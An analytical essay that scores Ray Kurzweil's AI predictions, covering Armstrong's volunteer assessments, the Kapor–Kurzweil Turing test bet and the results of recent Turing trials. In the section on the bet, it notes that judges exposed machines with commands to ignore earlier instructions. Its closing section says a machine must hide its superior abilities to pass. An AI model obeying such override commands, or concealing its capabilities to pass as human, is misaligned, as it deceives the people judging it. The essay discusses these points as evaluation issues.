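| 1999 | People use translation software in ordinary conversation and wear glasses that caption speech | 2019 |
| 2001 | Computers read on their own and understand what they have read | "By the second decade" of the century |
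| 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test, with intelligence indistinguishable from a human's | End of the 2020s |
| 2024 | Computers reach the level of human intelligence | 2029 |

Genetic algorithms are programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection. The 2005 wording comes from *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, and the 2024 entry comes from Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

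Kurzweil is most explicit about what "human level" covers in his 2001 essay, where he includes musical and artistic talent, creativity, moving through the physical world and responding properly to people's emotions. He also expects a machine that reaches this level to "necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy skills from one another, work faster and remember more.

Machines haven't followed that order. They passed the best humans at chess and Go long before they could hold a conversation.

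### How other people have scored him

The best-documented check is *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford. He divided the 1999 book's forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale. Thirty-four people took part, and 24 of them rated every statement. Of all 3,078 verdicts, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

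*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* counted a statement as true only if it was true in 2019, and volunteers had to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to happen remotely, which became true a few months into 2020.

An earlier exercise of Armstrong's, *Assessing Kurzweil*, covered 172 statements about 2009 from the same book. Two separate groups of volunteers marked them:

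| Exercise | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rates his own accuracy far higher. He has claimed 102 correct out of 108 predictions (94%) and, on another count, 127 out of 147 (86%). Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, went through a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and put their accuracy at 7%. An article repeating the 86% figure had linked to that same list.

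None of these totals covers only the statements about AI. Armstrong's summary of the 2019 results doesn't separate those from the rest, many of which are about virtual reality. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These five describe things like three-dimensional phone calls and artificial touch realistic enough for simulated sex. The statement the volunteers thought most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

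The summary singles out one statement connected with AI, that people now fully recognise the brain as a collection of specialised regions, each wired in its own way. More than 46% of the volunteers couldn't decide whether this was true. One reader objected that it was hardly a prediction, since anatomists had known most of it for centuries.

Kurzweil's AI predictions may have been more accurate than average. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who looked over the 2019 list in about 2020 but didn't score it, had the impression that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had all become usable in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them from the methods of the time. Kurzweil's claim that neural networks would take up most computing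 was probably false in 2019, when most computers still spent their time on ordinary programs, but nobody keeps the statistics needed to check.

### How the same forecaster gets 94% and 7%

Part of the gap comes from how a marker cuts up the text. Suppose a book makes predictions of three sentences each, and every sentence has an independent 70% chance of being true. The book's score then depends on the marking rule:

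- 70% if each sentence counts separately
- 78% if a prediction counts as right when most of its sentences are
- 34% if all three have to be right

One forum user regraded some of the predictions in Armstrong's sample and gave Kurzweil 10–20%, while Armstrong had given him about 50%. The user said the scores differed because Armstrong accepted predictions that were mostly right, and that grading sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

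In his predictions for 2009, Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%, although the second required no foresight. Splitting predictions can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is wrong, counting them separately gives four failures instead of one.

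Kurzweil's success rate also depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count. His 127 successes include 12 that he calls "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, his success rate would be 78%.

Readers also disagree about what ordinary words mean. One of the volunteers' complaints was that Kurzweil seems to call a technology "common" once people can buy it, regardless of its price or how few people buy it. And the 94% and the 7% refer to different lists of predictions.

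But marking rules can't explain everything, since Armstrong's two groups used the same scale for 2009 and still ended up 12 points apart. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. The claim about his self-assessment is well supported, but whether he is an acceptable forecaster is harder to judge without knowing how other people's predictions from 1999 would have scored on the same scale. Armstrong suspects that most would have done much worse, which is plausible but untested.

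### The Turing test and the bet on it

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, adapting a parlour game in which a man tries to pass for a woman. He left many details unspecified, including how long the conversation should last and how skilled the judge should be.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often quote these figures as the pass mark and time limit for his test, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well AI can imitate particular people, points out that they come from this separate prediction. Turing didn't say that a machine that fulfilled it would pass the test.

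In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). Kapor argued that a machine would lack the experience and emotions it needed to impersonate a person. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which fill in most of what Turing omitted. A committee with one member from each side of the bet and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the foils may lie about their lives.

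To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition exists because a generous judge could label everybody human. If the three judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, its median is 3, and it passes as long as two of the foils have a median of 3 or lower.

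A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify whether the computer must pass all of them or only one. With three trials and an independent 50% chance of passing each, it would pass at least one 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. The committee would have to settle this before the session, because afterwards each side would know which interpretation favored it.

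The bet is still open. Either side can call for an early session if it raises the money, and the final one is due in 2029. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test under the bet's terms in time.

### What the trials have found

In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of a conversation with it. He didn't claim the money from his bet, and said he expected many doubtful claims before a machine really passed.

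The most careful trial so far is by Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen, then chose which one seemed human. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
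|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The instructions to play this character doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit, much as a harness can account for part of a benchmark score. ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention, and they usually recognized it as a machine.

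Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is an odd way to pass. If they had noticed no difference between the machine and the person, they would have chosen it half the time. They did notice a difference, but they mistook the machine's style for the more human one. Llama's 56% is closer to strict parity, though it combines 45% among students with 65% among online workers.

Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. If Turing's 70% were the standard, the top four rows would all pass, because judges were right only 64% of the time even against GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions. That version fails Jones and Bergen's standard in the student group.

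The journal *PNAS* has since published the trial, as Rao reported in *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026). Other researchers have run new trials. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected the model to struggle with Finnish language and culture. In 36 games, the judges identified it correctly 17 times, were wrong 16 times and failed to decide three times. The model met the test's own criterion, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy on definite answers could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

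Speech was harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to dialogues between a human and a machine correctly identified them as human-machine dialogues 84% of the time. This doesn't affect the bet, which covers only text.

### Why none of this wins the bet

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes, shared between two |
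| Judges | Three people chosen by a committee | Students and online workers |
| Candidates | One computer, three people | One computer, one person |
| Verdict | A label for each candidate and a ranking | A choice between two |

A judge in the trial who divided the time evenly gave the machine two and a half minutes, while the bet allows two hours. The median game had eight messages. Judges made small talk about jobs or daily life in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, but few judges tried either. A committee that wanted the computer to fail would pick judges who knew these tricks.

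Extra time may not be enough, though. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the trial and found no simple link between a conversation's length and how easy it was to classify. But these conversations all lasted five minutes or less, so they can't show what a judge would learn in the second hour, when the machine has to stay consistent with a life story it made up in the first.

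In the same study, the human judges judged 55% of these pairs correctly. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, got 89% right when it read only the witnesses' messages. The transcripts therefore contained plenty of evidence that the judges missed, and "indistinguishable" meant indistinguishable to people. That is the right standard for the bet, because its rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has no help from a machine, including an external computer, so Kapor's side couldn't use GPTZero.

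The trial's models are also old by now. A 2026 model might do much better over two hours, but none of these trials tested one that way.

### The case that his predictions can be assessed

Some predictions are specific enough to need no interpretation. One commenter on Armstrong's first exercise credits Kurzweil with predicting in the 1980s that a computer would beat a human chess champion in 1998. That prediction named a task, an opponent and a year. Deep Blue beat the champion a year early, in 1997.

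Vaguer statements can also be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Armstrong's results suggest that this happens fairly often. He measured disagreement among the volunteers by the standard deviation of their marks, which would be about 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly over the five options. The average was 0.97, and it was zero for the five virtual-reality statements.

The bet is also evidence that ability can be specified in advance, at least for one task, by people willing to write several pages of rules. The two bettors disagreed about the future of AI, but they agreed on a test 27 years ahead.

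### The case that they can't

Most of Kurzweil's statements about ability don't specify the comparison group, the set of tasks or the price. Whoever judges them has to fill in these details later, when it is already known what machines can do, so supporters and critics can each choose a benchmark that favors their view. Critics will seldom run out of benchmarks that AI hasn't beaten, because designers keep replacing the tests that machines master with harder ones, as the ARC puzzles show.

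The volunteers' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because many of them came from the same online forum and may have interpreted the predictions the same way. A different group might agree just as closely on a different interpretation.

None of the ability predictions in the table includes a price, although Kurzweil was precise about price when predicting hardware. The bet sets no limit on cost, so a computer that needed a million dollars of electricity to chat for two hours could still win it.

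Each case is right, but about different statements. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the 1999 book as one of five case studies for a method that classifies AI predictions before judging them. This seems better than looking for a single percentage. Three of Kurzweil's statements get quite different verdicts.

### Computers that read and understand

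In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected these "by the second decade" of the century, which, read generously, means by the end of December 2020. He didn't specify which readers the computers had to match or what they had to read.

A supporter of Kurzweil's prediction can cite SQuAD1.1, a reading test on which Google's BERT beat the human score in 2018, two years before the deadline, although that score came from a single worker. A critic can cite SuperGLUE, on which DeBERTa passed the human baseline in early January 2021, days after the deadline. A stricter critic can dismiss both results, because BERT's accuracy on another language task fell to the level of chance once researchers removed the cues it had relied on.

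Kurzweil's prediction cannot be scored without choosing one of these tests, and nothing in the essay favours one over the others. He was right if reading means answering questions about a short passage, but too early if it means understanding that holds up against trick questions.

### Human-level intelligence by 2029

This prediction has a date and, in the 2001 essay, something like a list of abilities. It has no comparison group and no rule for combining results across the abilities. A system that composed better than most musicians but couldn't walk across a cluttered room would pass if its results were averaged and fail if it were judged by its worst task.

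GPT-5 scored 57% under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers only thinking. A model could therefore score 100% without having a body. Kurzweil's supporters could then fairly say he was right, though his critics could dispute this by quoting his own words about moving through the physical world.

Nearly everyone would agree that Kurzweil was right if machines in 2029 matched skilled adults at everything on his list, including physical work, and that he was wrong if they were behind on most of it. Machines' results in mathematics, programming and written diagnosis already make the second outcome unlikely. The result seems to be heading somewhere between the two, where people would disagree about whether he was right, most likely because of robots. Kurzweil could remove most of the doubt now by specifying which people machines must match, at which tasks and at what price.

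### A passed Turing test by 2029

The prediction can be assessed on the bet's terms because the rules fix the task, conditions, measure and deadline, and the comparison group will be three actual people. The number of trials the computer must pass is still undecided, but the committee can set it beforehand.

Kurzweil's 2005 book treats passing the Turing test as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. Yet a text chat can't test whether a machine can move through a room, which his own definition requires. The test also penalises a machine for being too good, so a computer will have to hide most of what it does better than people to win Kurzweil his bet. In Jones and Bergen's trial, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked as human the witness that didn't know something any AI should know.
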